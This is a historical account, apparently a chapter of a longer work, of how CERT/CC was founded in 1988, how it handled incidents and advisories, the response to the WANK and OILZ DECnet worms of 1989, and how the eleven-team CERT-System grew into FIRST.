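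GAO later found that the break-ins had affected several sites in November and December, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The intruders used a flaw in FTPD, a UNIX program for transferring files. Berkeley had published a patch for it in October. Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. At Livermore, the computers that ran Berkeley UNIX had the patch, but the vendor of the laboratory's other machines had not supplied one. Without the source code, the staff could not write their own. Once inside, the intruders added accounts and altered system programs so that they could return after someone fixed the flaw.

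The worm had shown the need for people who could analyze an unfamiliar program overnight. But at Mitre and Livermore the flaw was already known and a fix existed, so the task was to make sure every vendor supplied it and every site installed it. A permanent office is better suited to that steady work than a network of volunteers who gather for emergencies.

DARPA decided to create the center about two weeks before Mitre found its intruder, so the break-ins cannot have caused the decision. They probably made the center harder to delay, although no document connects them to the date of the announcement. The center received its first call on the evening of 6 December, from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers.

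### The design announced on 6 December

Sources disagree about the date of the press release. Claims Journal gives 6 December, as do Slayton and Clarke. Druffel says the center began work that day but dates the press release 12 December, and a copy on a university computer is dated 13 December. The later dates may come from copies that people passed on over the network.

The name Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, originally referred to the whole group of experts who would respond to an emergency. Most of them worked outside the Pittsburgh office, which was called the CERT Coordination Center. DARPA explained that the computers and networks in use were so varied that no single organization could keep enough expertise on staff. Solutions had to come from "an organized community response of experts", and the center's job was to provide support and coordinate their work.

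By June 1989 the center itself had five people and could call on more than 100 specialists. Scherlis and Squires had proposed a similar arrangement, but with three levels of membership and formal appointments. The center preserved the old boy network and added a permanent staff. In a notice from the center that month, DeHart (1989) wrote that its mission was to "supplement existing mechanisms" by which informally organized experts dealt with emergencies.

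The center could recommend that a university install a patch or that a vendor write one, but it had no authority to make them comply. DARPA could hardly have given it that authority, since DARPA did not own the campus computers or control the companies. Sites could at least report break-ins without fear that the center would penalize them. But the center could do nothing about a manager who ignored its advice, and the Mitre case showed how much damage one unpatched machine could do. CERT officials told GAO that they would have to earn credibility before people acted on their recommendations. They expected to depend on DARPA's money until the Internet community recognized the center's value and found other ways to pay for it, probably within three to five years.

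GAO's report also makes it possible to compare the main recommendations of 8 November with what existed seven months later.

| What the meeting wanted | Position in June 1989, according to GAO |
|---|---|
| A coordination center supported by NIST and the NSA | A center at the SEI, paid for by DARPA; NIST and the National Computer Security Center were among the organizations it was building relations with |
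| Specialists arranged in advance | More than 100 on call |
| A telephone broadcast network | A computer system at NIST and another from the National Computer Security Center, for use if Internet mail failed |
| A way to authenticate fixes | No measure reported |
| The continued trust of the old boy network | Experts willing to help, but a center that still had to establish its credibility |

The lack of progress on authentication is the most surprising, because the meeting had asked for it and the Defense Department's review team had required it of the national center. DARPA did not mention it when describing the team's functions. A center with a known telephone number partly made up for this, because a manager who doubted a patch could call and ask about it.

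### A prototype for other teams

DARPA intended the center to serve research users of the Internet and to be a "prototype for similar operations in other computer communities". A group of users with different machines or a different network could form its own team on the same pattern. The National Computer Security Center and NIST, though neither ran the first center, would take a leading role in coordinating the creation of these teams.

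This design followed from the argument about expertise. A team that knew UNIX would be of limited use to the managers of a DECnet network, who needed people familiar with Digital Equipment's software. The design also suited the way the government worked, since each agency could keep control of its own computers and decide how much to spend on protecting them. The drawback was that several teams might investigate the same attack without knowing about each other's work.

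Druffel includes "a federation" of response teams among the original principles. If he remembers correctly, the founders had something like FIRST in mind from the first weeks. The evidence from 1988 is more limited. The press release provides for more teams and for help in creating them, but contains no plan for how they would exchange information. The charter, as Druffel reproduces it, makes the center a model for other organizations but does not mention an association. Druffel was writing long after FIRST was established, and may have made the early idea clearer than it was at the time.

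The idea of separate teams spread quickly. The Department of Energy began setting up a center at Livermore in February 1989. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described "a flurry of attempts" to prepare for the next attack, with several teams offering service around the clock.

### GAO's case for a focal point

GAO approved of the new centers but thought them insufficient, because they could not make up for the Internet's lack of central management. In its June 1989 report, it recommended that the President's Science Advisor, who headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinate the creation of an interagency group to act as a "security focal point". The group would include the five agencies that paid for research networks. GAO chose the Office because it was already leading the planning for a National Research Network, a faster successor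 to the Internet.

The group would set security policy for the Internet, support existing work, and consult users, vendors, technical bodies, NIST and the NSA. GAO said, for example, that the group could do better than the agencies separately at developing a policy on patches that took account of all half a million users. It could also better coordinate the emergency teams that different organizations were forming and reduce duplication among them. GAO identified this problem, the main weakness of the many-teams design, when there were still very few teams.

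GAO's proposed group would consist of federal agencies, while many of the computers belonged to universities and many of the flaws were in commercial software. The agencies could attach conditions to their grants, but GAO did not explain how the group would get a reluctant vendor to issue a patch.

It is unclear whether the Science Advisor ever set up such a group. CERT/CC and NIST took the first practical step toward coordinating the teams by inviting responders to a workshop in the summer of 1989. They could not require anyone to attend, but 79 people registered from computer companies, security firms, government agencies, and research organizations.

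## How the CERT Coordination Center handled incidents

The center began with very few people, led by Richard Pethia, a program manager at the SEI. By the end of its first week, according to Slayton and Clarke, he had found four people at the institute who could work for it part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, who already worked for Pethia, had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering. He answered the telephone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to someone at the institute with the right technical knowledge. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, heard about this, decided she could do the same and joined the team.

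Specialists arrived more slowly. Kenneth van Wyk came in June 1989 from Lehigh University's computing center, where he had dealt with hackers and viruses and started a mailing list on computer viruses. The CERT Coordination Center was still finding staff through personal contacts, and Spafford, an active member of the list, helped recruit van Wyk.

### Trusting an office

During the worm, managers typically accepted a patch because they knew Keith Bostic or knew someone who did. Hardly any managers knew Zajicek or Killcrece. To describe a break-in to a stranger and follow that person's advice, they had to trust the office the person worked for. Pethia said the center's mission was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies". A telephone number that someone always answered could serve the Internet's half million users, most of whom had no personal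 contacts at Berkeley or MIT.

The center still relied on people who knew one another. *CERT* (1990), an article in the SEI's own magazine, *Bridge*, reported that it had more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. William Scherlis of DARPA told the magazine that the worm had been a "sad signal of the end of the era of widespread trust" on the Internet. He wanted to tighten security without making the network less useful to researchers.

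The new office had few written rules. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis Of Security Incidents On The Internet 1989-1995*, reconstructed its early practice from its records and conversations with its staff. He found that the staff resisted attempts to formalize their work because they wanted to use their own judgment in each case. The main exception was confidentiality, for which they agreed on ground rules fairly quickly. New employees learned through a long apprenticeship.

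### From a telephone call to a repair

Most reports of break-ins came by email, and some by telephone. The person assigned to the hotline handled these reports and all other open cases for one or two weeks, then briefed a successor. According to Howard, the incident response staff grew from two people to about six in the first year.

The person on duty first judged how serious the report was, with help from the outside specialists if necessary, and then helped the site's system manager find out how the intruder had got in. This was often simple. By March 1990, according to Bridge, most incidents were due to weak passwords or to known flaws that a site had not fixed. Many callers therefore needed only an existing patch or advice on passwords, which a newcomer to security could provide by telephone. The manager then closed the hole and, if the intruder had left another way in, as at Livermore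 in 1988, found and removed that too.

A break-in rarely involved only one site. About 60 percent of the incidents in Howard's study involved two, the one under attack and the one the attack came from, and the largest involved more than 1,500. The center contacted the other sites, and sometimes told managers about intruders they had not noticed. This was probably the most valuable thing it could do that a victim could not, because it received reports from many sites and could see when they described the same intruder, while a manager had only the logs of his own machines.

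The center did not publish the names of the sites involved. It also withheld them from other victims of the same intruder unless the site gave permission, and its staff would "neither confirm nor deny" that a site had been involved. Howard gives two reasons for these rules. Naming a site, particularly during an incident, could attract more attackers. Sites also feared bad publicity and might stop reporting, which was voluntary, if the center did not guarantee confidentiality.

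The rules made it harder for victims to compare findings, as Berkeley, MIT and Purdue had done, though imperfectly, during the worm. Two sites that dealt only with the center might never learn that they had the same problem, because each received only the information that concerned it. Generally, only the response team could see how far an incident extended.

The center's record-keeping made it hard for the staff to see this themselves. They kept handwritten notes and stored email in order of arrival, without numbering the incidents or sorting them by site. They relied on memory and conversation, often in chance meetings "around the coffee pot", to recognize that two reports belonged together. Every open case also passed to a different person every week or two. The staff could manage this way with the 59 incidents that Howard found for 1989, about one a week. In 1991 there were 372, about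 one a day, and by the beginning of 1992 the staff could no longer keep up. They began to track incidents by site, and later numbered each one and assigned one person to handle it from beginning to end.

### From a reported flaw to an advisory

Users and vendors also reported software flaws, whether or not anyone had exploited them. The staff tested each reported flaw and recorded the real ones in a database, along with any patch or workaround (a way to avoid a flaw without repairing the program). They gave the technical details only to the vendor and others who needed them to fix the flaw. The vendor, the center's staff or outside experts then developed a remedy.

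Once there was a remedy, the center published an advisory. The advisory described the flaw in general terms and explained to managers how to remove it or reduce the danger, but not how to exploit it. Pethia told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that the center did not disclose a flaw until a repair or workaround existed, unless there was a major threat.

The first advisory, CA-88:01, concerned FTPD, the program that intruders had exploited at Mitre and Livermore. The flaw was already known, and Berkeley's patch was two months old when the center opened. But the center could at least use an advisory to tell managers to look for the patch.

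The list of advisories attached to Pethia's testimony has one from 1988, seven from 1989, 12 from 1990 and 23 from 1991. Thirteen of the 43 titles name a Sun Microsystems product. This does not mean that Sun's software was the least secure, because research sites owned many Sun workstations. The center also usually waited for a remedy before issuing an advisory, so a vendor that repaired its flaws promptly would appear on the list more often than one that ignored them.

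The center could also turn reports of break-ins into a public warning, as it did in advisory CA-90:02 of March 1990. The advisory was titled an "intruder warning", while most others that year were named for a vendor's product or a flaw in it. By Howard's count, it was one of only twelve advisories from 1989 to 1995 that gave some information about particular incidents. To issue such a warning, the center had to collect reports from separate sites, recognize a common danger and describe it without identifying the victims. It did not always have to wait for a vendor, since most intruders at the time were using weak passwords and flaws that already had fixes, and managers could check for those the same day.

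### Waiting for the vendors

An advisory about a new flaw was harder to time, because intruders could read it too, just as they could read Berkeley's public patches. Even an advisory without attack instructions showed them which program to examine. Pethia described intruders as a well-connected community that shared its methods quickly, while system managers were often overworked and had trouble keeping up with security news. Publishing a flaw before there was a remedy would have helped the intruders most. But while the center waited, intruders who already knew about the flaw could keep using it, and managers did not know to watch the program or turn it off.

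How long managers went uninformed therefore depended largely on the vendors. Network users told GAO that more than a month after the worm, several vendors had still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. Both flaws were already widely known, so secrecy was no longer protecting anyone. Sun reportedly published its fix within five days, which suggests that the delays partly reflected the vendors' priorities.

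Some of the vendors' difficulties were real. The officials who had told GAO about the cost of patches also had trouble keeping track of customers without maintenance contracts. Contractors had resold some of the machines, so the officials' company might not know who owned them. A Defense official added that sites without a support contract might receive no new releases. The center could help because an advisory sent over the network could reach owners missing from the vendor's records.

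### Objections to secrecy

The center's confidentiality was controversial throughout the period that Howard studied. Critics argued that it left attackers better informed than defenders, because attackers told one another about flaws and vulnerable sites while ordinary system managers heard nothing until the center published an advisory. They also argued that customers could not consider a product's security record when buying it, so vendors had less reason to improve. The center's staff replied that stricter confidentiality improved security because it made flaws harder for attackers to find and encouraged victims to report incidents.

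Howard assessed these arguments separately for the names of sites, the details of incidents and the flaws themselves. He supported the center's refusal to name sites. He reasoned that if it published the names, sites would stop reporting, and it would soon have little to publish. He wanted more openness about incidents, and proposed that the center regularly release data with the names removed. His own study was the first such release by any response team.

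He reached no firm conclusion about disclosing flaws, because his data did not show whether disclosure led to more attacks or to faster repairs. He described the possibility of disclosing a flaw in stages. Vendors would receive the details first, and sites would learn enough to protect themselves once a remedy existed. Everyone would receive the full details later, which would put pressure on any vendor or site that had done nothing.

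Howard had some ties to the center. He wrote his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, one member of his committee worked at the center, and another employee checked that he could release the material. His argument about names is still persuasive, because it follows from reporting being voluntary. The case for withholding information about flaws is weaker, because it depended on intruders not knowing about them, and Pethia himself testified that intruders spread such knowledge quickly.

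There is less evidence about delays in answering people who contacted the center. Phrack, an online magazine for hackers, reprinted a letter in which Pethia apologized that a request might have gone unanswered. He had found the oversight while reviewing the center's correspondence. The request was for general information about the center, so the letter does not show that emergencies had to wait.

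### Counting incidents

To count the incidents, Howard had to piece them together himself. For the period up to May 1992, he read more than 10,000 messages in chronological order and grouped those that seemed to concern the same intruder. He searched for site names and distinctive details. In one case, the intruders often left a backdoor on network port 87, so any message that mentioned this port probably belonged to that case.

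He found eight incidents for December 1988. The table gives his totals for the following years and the estimated number of Internet hosts each July, which he took from a regular survey. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Year | Incidents | Hosts in July | Incidents per 10,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 59 | 130,000 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 258 | 276,400 | 9.3 |
| 1991 | 372 | 569,373 | 6.5 |
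| 1992 | 524 | 1,067,588 | 4.9 |
| 1993 | 789 | 1,923,304 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 1,280 | 3,225,177 | 4.0 |
| 1995 | 1,277 | 6,641,541 | 1.9 |

Incidents reported to the center more than quadrupled between 1989 and 1990, while the number of hosts roughly doubled. Howard suggests that the center needed time to become known. If so, part of the increase came from more people knowing whom to call, not from more attacks. After 1990, reported incidents continued to grow until 1994, but more slowly than the Internet. Individual hosts may have become safer, or their managers may have become less likely to report attacks.

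Pethia gave the Senate the center's own totals of 132 incidents for 1989 and over 2,400 for 1995, both about twice Howard's. The most likely reason is that Howard combined reports from different sites about the same incident. In the center's later records, at least, one incident could have several files. Neither method is wrong, but figures from the two series are not comparable.

Incident counts also combine very different events. Of the 4,567 incidents in Howard's study, 268 were false alarms. In 28 percent of the rest, an intruder gained full control of at least one machine. In another 24 percent, the intruder got into an ordinary user's account, and in 38 percent, the intruder tried to get in and failed. The remainder were mostly misuse, such as trading pirated software. Many incidents lasted a day or two, but one lasted almost two years. Howard dated each incident in his totals by when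 the center heard about it, which could be months after it began.

Nobody knew how many attacks went unreported. Howard estimated that the Internet had between 1,200 and 22,800 incidents in 1995, so the center may have heard about nearly all of them or only about one in 18. He was more confident about severe incidents, and thought the center had missed at most 4 percent of them. The records contain little about what sites did after they received advice, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the center's help made later break-ins less likely.

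## Many response teams and the WANK worm

CERT/CC served researchers on the Internet. Its constituency did not include weapons laboratories with classified computers or astronomers who received their data over DECnet. By November 1990, at least nine other American teams were serving groups like these. In October 1989, when most of these teams were new, the WANK worm spread over DECnet and reached the users of several of them at once.

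### Why one center was not enough

Pethia and van Wyk described two types of constituency, which need different types of response team. A team for a user constituency, such as an agency, knows the agency's people and rules, while a team for a technology constituency, such as the owners of one type of machine, knows how that machine works. They warned that methods one community accepts can fail in another.

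Departmental orders required Department of Energy staff to report computer incidents to their site's security managers, a rule that CERT/CC could not have imposed on a university. In September 1990, the department's response team, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), complained that system managers still too often failed to report break-ins after the team had told them of one. CIAC said it did not report incidents itself, so managers could ask it for help without setting off an official inquiry.

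Workload was another reason for having several teams. According to the Software Engineering Institute (2003), the plan was never to rely on one organization, because a single team could not have met such different needs or handled all the calls.

But the two kinds of constituency overlapped. A VAX computer at a physics laboratory might belong to the Department of Energy, connect to a network for physicists, and run the same operating system as machines at NASA. In the year to September 1990, CIAC issued bulletins on UNIX, Digital's VMS operating system, supercomputers, Macintosh and PC viruses, and an industrial control system. An agency's team therefore had to know many kinds of system, and a flaw in any of them could concern several teams.

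### The teams of 1989 and 1990

| Team | Sponsor | Constituency |
|---|---|---|
| CIAC, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Department of Energy | Over 100,000 computers at more than 70 sites, classified and unclassified |
| Security Coordination Center, at SRI International | Defense Communications Agency | Users of the unclassified Defense Data Network, including MILNET |
| SPAN security team, at Goddard Space Flight Center | NASA | Sites on SPAN |
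| Air Force, Army and Navy teams | The three services | Each service's own users |

NIST, NASA's Ames Research Center and Goddard itself also had teams by November 1990. All of these teams served a federal agency or a network that an agency managed. Nobody had formed a team specifically for owners of VMS machines, although the SPAN team came close, since most computers on SPAN ran VMS. Green and Sisson describe the SPAN team at work in December 1988, the month CERT/CC opened, so NASA's DECnet effort did not begin as a copy of CERT/CC.

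The Defense Communications Agency created the DDN Security Coordination Center after DARPA created CERT/CC, because MILNET users had no central source of security fixes. SRI already ran an information center for them, but it was not equipped for security problems. The National Research Council counted the new center among the teams with 24-hour service, but the center's 1989 bulletin, *W.COM ("WANK") Worm on SPAN Network*, gave telephone hours of 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific time and referred technical questions to CERT/CC. At least in October 1989, the center seems to have mainly distributed other people's findings.

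### The workshop of summer 1989

The organizers of the first workshop for response teams knew the teams would need to communicate. Pethia (1989) wrote in *Computer Security Workshop Announcement* that NIST was working with the Department of Energy, the Defense Communications Agency and the National Computer Security Center on a "cooperative network" of centers. Each would serve "a specific user or technical constituency", a distinction he and van Wyk explained the following year.

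The workshop took place at the SEI in Pittsburgh on 31 July and 1 August. Candidates had to submit a one- or two-page position statement, and a planning committee chose the participants. The organizers planned nine working groups, on subjects such as vendors, criminal investigations and incident handling. One group was to study emergency and routine communication between response centers.

The 79 people who registered included staff from IBM and AT&T, from new security firms such as Trusted Information Systems, and from military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Slayton and Clarke note that some Canadian officials took part in the early workshops. The group was wider than the one that met after the Morris worm, which included no one from the software vendors. But the workshop could only recommend measures, and the next worm appeared eleven weeks later.

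### The worm of December 1988

Green and Sisson put the worldwide DECnet Internet at about 12,000 computers, more than 2,800 of them on SPAN. The network had already had a worm, a program called HI.COM that someone released from a university computer in Switzerland at 4:52 p.m. Eastern time on 22 December 1988. John McMahon, who managed a computer at Goddard, noticed it about ten minutes later.

The program picked DECnet addresses at random and copied itself to any machine that responded. It then tried to run there through TASK 0, a feature that let one computer execute commands sent by another. If that failed, it tried the account name DECNET with the password DECNET. It mailed each infected machine's welcome banner back to Switzerland, which gave its author a list of the machines it had infected. At midnight on Christmas Eve, it was programmed to send all users of the machine a greeting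 signed "Father Christmas" and then stop.

About half of the 12,000 computers received a copy, but the Swiss machine's records show that only 79 sent back a banner. Most of the others had TASK 0 switched off or were protected by other precautions. Several organizations sent instructions for stopping the worm, and by the end of 23 December it had almost disappeared from the wider network. It continued inside the Swiss university, whose outside line was down for scheduled maintenance, and ran on 46 of the 610 machines there.

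Several days later, the SPAN team checked the 79 machines again and found that more than three-quarters still had TASK 0 open. The quick remedy had been to remove the feature, but managers kept it because it let nearby computers share equipment such as printers. The team then offered them several other ways to protect it. The team also began working with the other DECnet networks on formal procedures for worms, and each major network named people to deal with security.

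The outbreak also left many people with copies of the worm. Someone sent it to everyone on VIRUS-L, a mailing list about computer viruses. Anyone who wanted to write another DECnet worm could start from an example that had worked.

### WANK

On 16 October 1989, SPAN's network control told CERT/CC that a worm was attacking its VAX computers. Infected machines displayed a banner reading "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", which gave the worm its name. CERT/CC (1989) considered it very similar to the Father Christmas worm. The WANK worm could not spread over the Internet protocols, even from a machine connected to both SPAN and the Internet.

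R. Kevin Oberman, an engineer at Livermore, had an analysis ready by 3:30 that afternoon, Pacific time. According to his report, the worm chose a machine at random and requested a list of logged-in users. It rang them through PHONE, a program for conversations between users, apparently just to annoy them. Then it tried to log in under their names and a list of common account names, using either a blank password or the name itself. It copied itself to an account it could enter, preferably one with special privileges, and started again from there. Like its predecessor, it could also get in through the default DECnet account and run through TASK 0.

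On the new machine, the worm did the following:

- It looked for a process whose name began with "NETW_", the sign of another copy, and quit if it found one.
- It changed the password of the default DECnet account and mailed the new one to an account on SPAN.
- If it had enough privileges, it installed its banner, blocked mail to the system manager's account and changed the login procedure so that users seemed to see their files being deleted.
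- It added lines to command files, which are stored lists of commands. When a privileged user ran one of these files, the added lines reopened an account named FIELD with a password the intruder knew.

The false deletions were alarming but harmless. The altered command files were more dangerous, because they could reopen the machine after its manager had removed the worm. Oberman and CERT/CC warned managers about this, and CERT/CC advised them to check every command file on the system.

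The WANK worm checked for other copies of itself, and Oberman described it as always quitting if it found one. He therefore wrote a short program that did nothing except run under the name NETW_BLOCK, which an arriving worm would treat as another copy. Morris had probably anticipated this kind of decoy when he let one in seven copies of his own worm skip a similar check. Oberman's program gave managers time to change passwords and close the other holes, but an editor's note warned that it would fail against altered versions of WANK.

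Better tools followed within days. Oberman wrote a program that searched a machine for the weaknesses WANK used, and McMahon wrote ANTIWANK, which killed running copies. Digital had already included a repair for the default account in a recent release of VMS. CIAC's *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989), issued on 20 October, described where managers could get all three.

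By then WANK had infected about 60 to 70 systems, mostly outside the Department of Energy, and seemed to be slowing down. Ron Tencati, SPAN's security manager, thought it had attacked many more. He said a machine was immune if its manager had protected TASK 0 and the default account, and if no user's password matched the account name. After the previous worm, SPAN's staff had recommended closing TASK 0 and had tried to help the sites that left it open. WANK therefore succeeded mostly through old security holes, as had the late-November 1988 break-ins on the Internet.

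### OILZ and the question of origin

A second version was spreading by the end of the month. CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989), dated 30 October, reported attacks on more than 60 sites. The new version named its processes OILZ instead of NETW, so a decoy that relied on the old name would not have stopped it. It also appeared to change the password of every account it entered, privileged or not. The 20 October tools worked against both versions, so sites that had used them were safe. According to the Software Engineering Institute, OILZ infected many sites whose administrators had ignored the first warnings.

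Some of those administrators may never have seen a warning. CIAC addressed its OILZ notice to about 110 named people at laboratories, contractors and Department of Energy offices, and relied on them to pass it on. CIAC wrote in its review of the year that some users and system managers received its bulletins late or not at all.

Suspicion about the worm's origin fell on Australia. The FBI had contacted Australian law enforcement as early as 1988 about hackers attacking American networks, but Slayton and Clarke report the worm's Australian origin only as a suspicion. WANK mailed its passwords to a SPAN account that someone anywhere on the DECnet Internet might have used.

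### One worm, several descriptions

The response began much faster than in November 1988. SPAN's staff knew whom to call, and CIAC sent Oberman's analysis to Energy sites on the evening he wrote it. CERT/CC published it the next day and the DDN Security Coordination Center the day after that. The new teams also had a worm that was easier to analyze, since WANK was written in VMS's command language and anyone who captured a copy could read it. MIT and Berkeley had needed a night's work to turn the Morris worm back into source code.

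Oberman admitted that he had worked "with more haste than I care for", and the teams distributed his mistakes along with his analysis. Other reports added their own:

- He gave the name of the account that received the stolen passwords as GEMTOP. It was GEMPAK. CERT/CC's advisory has the right name, but the DDN bulletin, dated a day later, still has the wrong one. CIAC corrected it on 20 October.
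- Early notices called the program W.COM, after a file it supposedly created. McMahon concluded that it created no such file, and that a defense based on putting an empty W.COM in its place would not work. CIAC printed his conclusion in the same notice as instructions from Tencati that still listed W.COM among the worm's files.
- The first reports said that the worm erased files. Oberman had found on the first day that it only pretended to, but CIAC was still correcting the reports four days later.

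The wrong account name could mislead a careful manager. Oberman had written that some versions might use a different address, so a manager who found GEMPAK in his copy could reasonably have concluded that he had a different version, when the only difference was Oberman's error. Actual differences between copies also made this harder to sort out. The worm modified its own code as it spread, and McMahon's comparison of copies from several sites suggested three separate starting versions.

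*Beyond preliminary analysis of the WANK and OILZ worms* (Longstaff and Schultz, 1993) is a case study of the problem. According to Slayton and Clarke's summary, computer scientists at different sites analyzed the worm independently and made small errors, which hid that they were all studying the same program. Longstaff and Schultz believed that responders could have acted sooner if they could have shared information "among trusted individuals". Both men were on CIAC's staff in October 1989, so they had direct knowledge of the response, but they also had a stake in better arrangements between teams.

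The Software Engineering Institute took a more favorable view. In its 2003 history, it called WANK an "example of successful collaboration" between CIAC, the SPAN team and CERT/CC, and described their warnings as helpful. In its own history, however, FIRST presents the worm as proof that teams needed to communicate and coordinate better.

The notices support parts of both accounts. The teams passed finished reports to one another, and CIAC's notice of 20 October combined the work of people at Livermore and NASA. But the teams had no way to compare findings before publishing them. If Oberman, McMahon and Tencati could have gone through their copies together, they would probably have noticed the disagreement over W.COM. Instead, CIAC printed their statements side by side, and managers had to decide which one to believe.

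Each team also had its own rules about who could read its notices. CIAC marked its notice of 20 October for official Energy Department use only and later reminded sites not to pass such bulletins to outsiders. Anyone on the Internet could download the tools from Livermore, but a university on SPAN was not officially allowed to read the notice that explained them and corrected the earlier errors. The SPAN team could still send its own instructions, but outsiders had no assurance of getting the same corrections as Energy sites.

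Sharing the worm's code was also difficult, because people needed copies to compare versions, but any copy could help someone write a new variant. CERT/CC noted on 17 October that many copies were already circulating by mail. On 23 October, Tencati (1989) forbade anyone on the DECnet Internet to post the code publicly and told sites to delete it unless the managers of SPAN or HEPnet, the physics network, had asked them to keep it. He threatened anyone who released the worm again with prosecution under the Computer Security Act of 1987. He probably meant the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which prosecutors had charged Morris. His notice went to all the response teams, in the United States and Europe, but did not set up a place where they could examine the code together.

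As soon as the first reports arrived, the Defense Department closed the bridges between MILNET and the rest of the Internet, as it had done twice in late 1988. The closure cut off its users' mail for about a day, and the bridges were due to reopen on the afternoon of 17 October. The DDN Security Coordination Center later explained that WANK could not infect MILNET and could cross it only if someone repackaged it for the Internet protocols.

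In November 1988, managers of infected machines often had no one to call. By October 1989 they could call any of several teams, but the teams had no agreed procedure for checking one another's findings, limiting who saw the code, or sending a correction to everyone who had received an error. Friends at different sites could still settle such matters by telephone, as Berkeley and MIT had done. WANK was also a small test, with fewer than a hundred known infections by 20 October, and the National Research Council noted in 1991 that none of the teams had yet faced an emergency as large as the Morris worm. The teams began discussing a formal network, and eleven of them formed one in November 1990.

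## From the CERT-System agreement of 1990 to FIRST

In June 1990, eight months after the WANK worm, NIST and CERT/CC held a second workshop for response teams. The Software Engineering Institute lists four speakers at a session on building a network of teams. Dennis Steinauer of NIST and Richard Pethia of CERT/CC discussed how to develop the network and make it work. Ronald Hysert of the Canadian System Security Centre gave a Canadian view, and Christopher Harvey, from the French part of SPAN, described the teams forming in Europe. These and other discussions produced two aims for the teams, which were to share information and to help one another during incidents if necessary.

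Representatives of eleven teams then signed a charter for the CERT-System. *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)* (1991), a conference paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes it as "an international affiliation" that offered a forum for ideas, shared information, solved common problems and developed strategies for responding to threats. The Software Engineering Institute dates the agreement to November 1990. The by-laws were still under review that month.

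Accounts differ on who took the lead. In *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability*, a NIST guide for federal agencies, Wack (1991) writes that NIST organized the association with CERT/CC, CIAC, NASA and other teams. Slayton and Clarke credit CERT/CC "and ten other incident response teams" and do not mention NIST at this point. NIST and CERT/CC had run the workshop together, and both were among the eleven teams, so the accounts probably differ only in emphasis.

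### The eleven founders

The list of founders comes from an appendix to FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992), the association's rules of 11 September 1992.

| Group | Initial members |
|---|---|
| US armed services | Air Force, Army and Navy teams |
| Defense Communications Agency | Team for the Defense Data Network |
| NASA | Teams at Ames Research Center and Goddard Space Flight Center, and the SPAN team |
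| US civilian agencies other than NASA | The Department of Energy's CIAC; NIST's Computer Security Resource and Response Center |
| University institute | CERT/CC |
| Outside the United States | SPAN-France |

Nine of the eleven founders were US government teams. CERT/CC was at a university, but DARPA paid for it, so every American founder depended on federal money. The other founder was French. According to the Software Engineering Institute, SPAN in France had traditionally been part of NASA's networks, so France saw the need for a team earlier than the rest of Europe. Canada had sent a speaker to the workshop but had no founding team.

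No computer manufacturer was on the list of initial members either, not even Digital Equipment, whose machines had carried both DECnet worms. Yet Pethia and van Wyk, writing in 1990, mention private firms in connection with the new system. No firm was an initial member, so they may have meant firms that took part in the discussions or that the founders expected to join. Some companies, including IBM, already had their own response teams, and the association later had a category of participant, the liaison, for organizations without one.

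### What remains of the 1990 charter

Wack cites a *CERT System Operational Framework*, which NIST published in 1990. No copy seems to have surfaced, but later documents give some idea of its contents.

The 1992 Framework appears to be a revision of the 1990 agreement. The purpose it gives for FIRST, to "share current information, solve common problems, and plan future strategies", is almost the same as the one the Livermore paper gives for the CERT-System. Its list of founders still includes the Defense Communications Agency, which had become the Defense Information Systems Agency in 1991. It also has provisions that make more sense for a new association in 1990 than for one almost two years old. Each founder was to have a seat on the first steering committee, and a random draw would decide which five of the eleven members served an extra year.

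The basic structure was also in place before September 1992. Wack's November 1991 guide describes a secretariat, a steering committee, a representative from each team, and separate categories for members and liaisons. It does not mention the rules about confidential information, so they may date from either 1990 or the revision.

### Why sources give different founding dates

Between 1989 and 1995 the association passed through several stages, and each of them could count as its beginning.

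| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and August 1989 | Response teams hold their first workshop |
| November 1990 | Eleven teams form the CERT-System |
| 11 September 1992 | The Operational Framework sets out the rules under the name FIRST |
| 19 March 1993 | NIST announces FIRST to the public |
| 7 August 1995 | FIRST incorporates in California |

FIRST traces the idea to 1989 and its founding to 1990. The 1989 workshop also began the series of annual conferences that FIRST now runs, which is another reason for the earlier date. The headline of NIST's press release, *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993), makes the group sound new. Slayton and Clarke date the original agreement to 1990, but in a footnote they refer to the press release for the members "at the founding of FIRST".

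The best founding date for FIRST is 1990. The press release describes FIRST as having grown from "11 original teams", and nine of those eleven were still members in 1993. The teams had renamed the association and revised its rules, but it was still the same association.

### The change of name

The old name was a problem because the center in Pittsburgh was also called CERT. Slayton and Clarke, citing an interview with van Wyk, explain that "CERT-System" suggested an organization built around the American CERT/CC. That made the name poorly suited to attracting foreign teams, especially since many responders expected other countries or regions to set up their own CERT systems. The new name, "Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams", did not refer to any particular team or country.

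Slayton and Clarke date the change to 1992, as most accounts do, but the new name was in use a little earlier. The Livermore paper still used "CERT-System" in October 1991, but Wack's guide used "FIRST" that November. A NIST bulletin based on the guide, *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability* (1992), also used "FIRST" the following February. Perhaps the members adopted the name informally in late 1991 and made it official with the Framework.

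### Rules for cooperation without authority

The founders could not give their association power over its members. The Air Force would not have let outsiders decide how it handled a break-in, and a French team had no reason to take orders from American agencies. The Framework therefore left each team in charge of its own work and regulated mainly how the teams used one another's information.

Membership was voluntary, and a team could resign at any time. Slayton and Clarke point out that existing members could not know every newcomer personally. A member therefore had to nominate each new team, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The committee could expel a team by the same majority if two members proposed it in writing and the team had a chance to reply.

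Each team had one vote at the annual general meeting, whatever the size of its constituency. CIAC, which served the whole Department of Energy, had one vote, the same as a team serving a single research center. But an agency with several teams had several votes. NASA had three of the original eleven votes, and the armed services and the Defense Communications Agency together had four.

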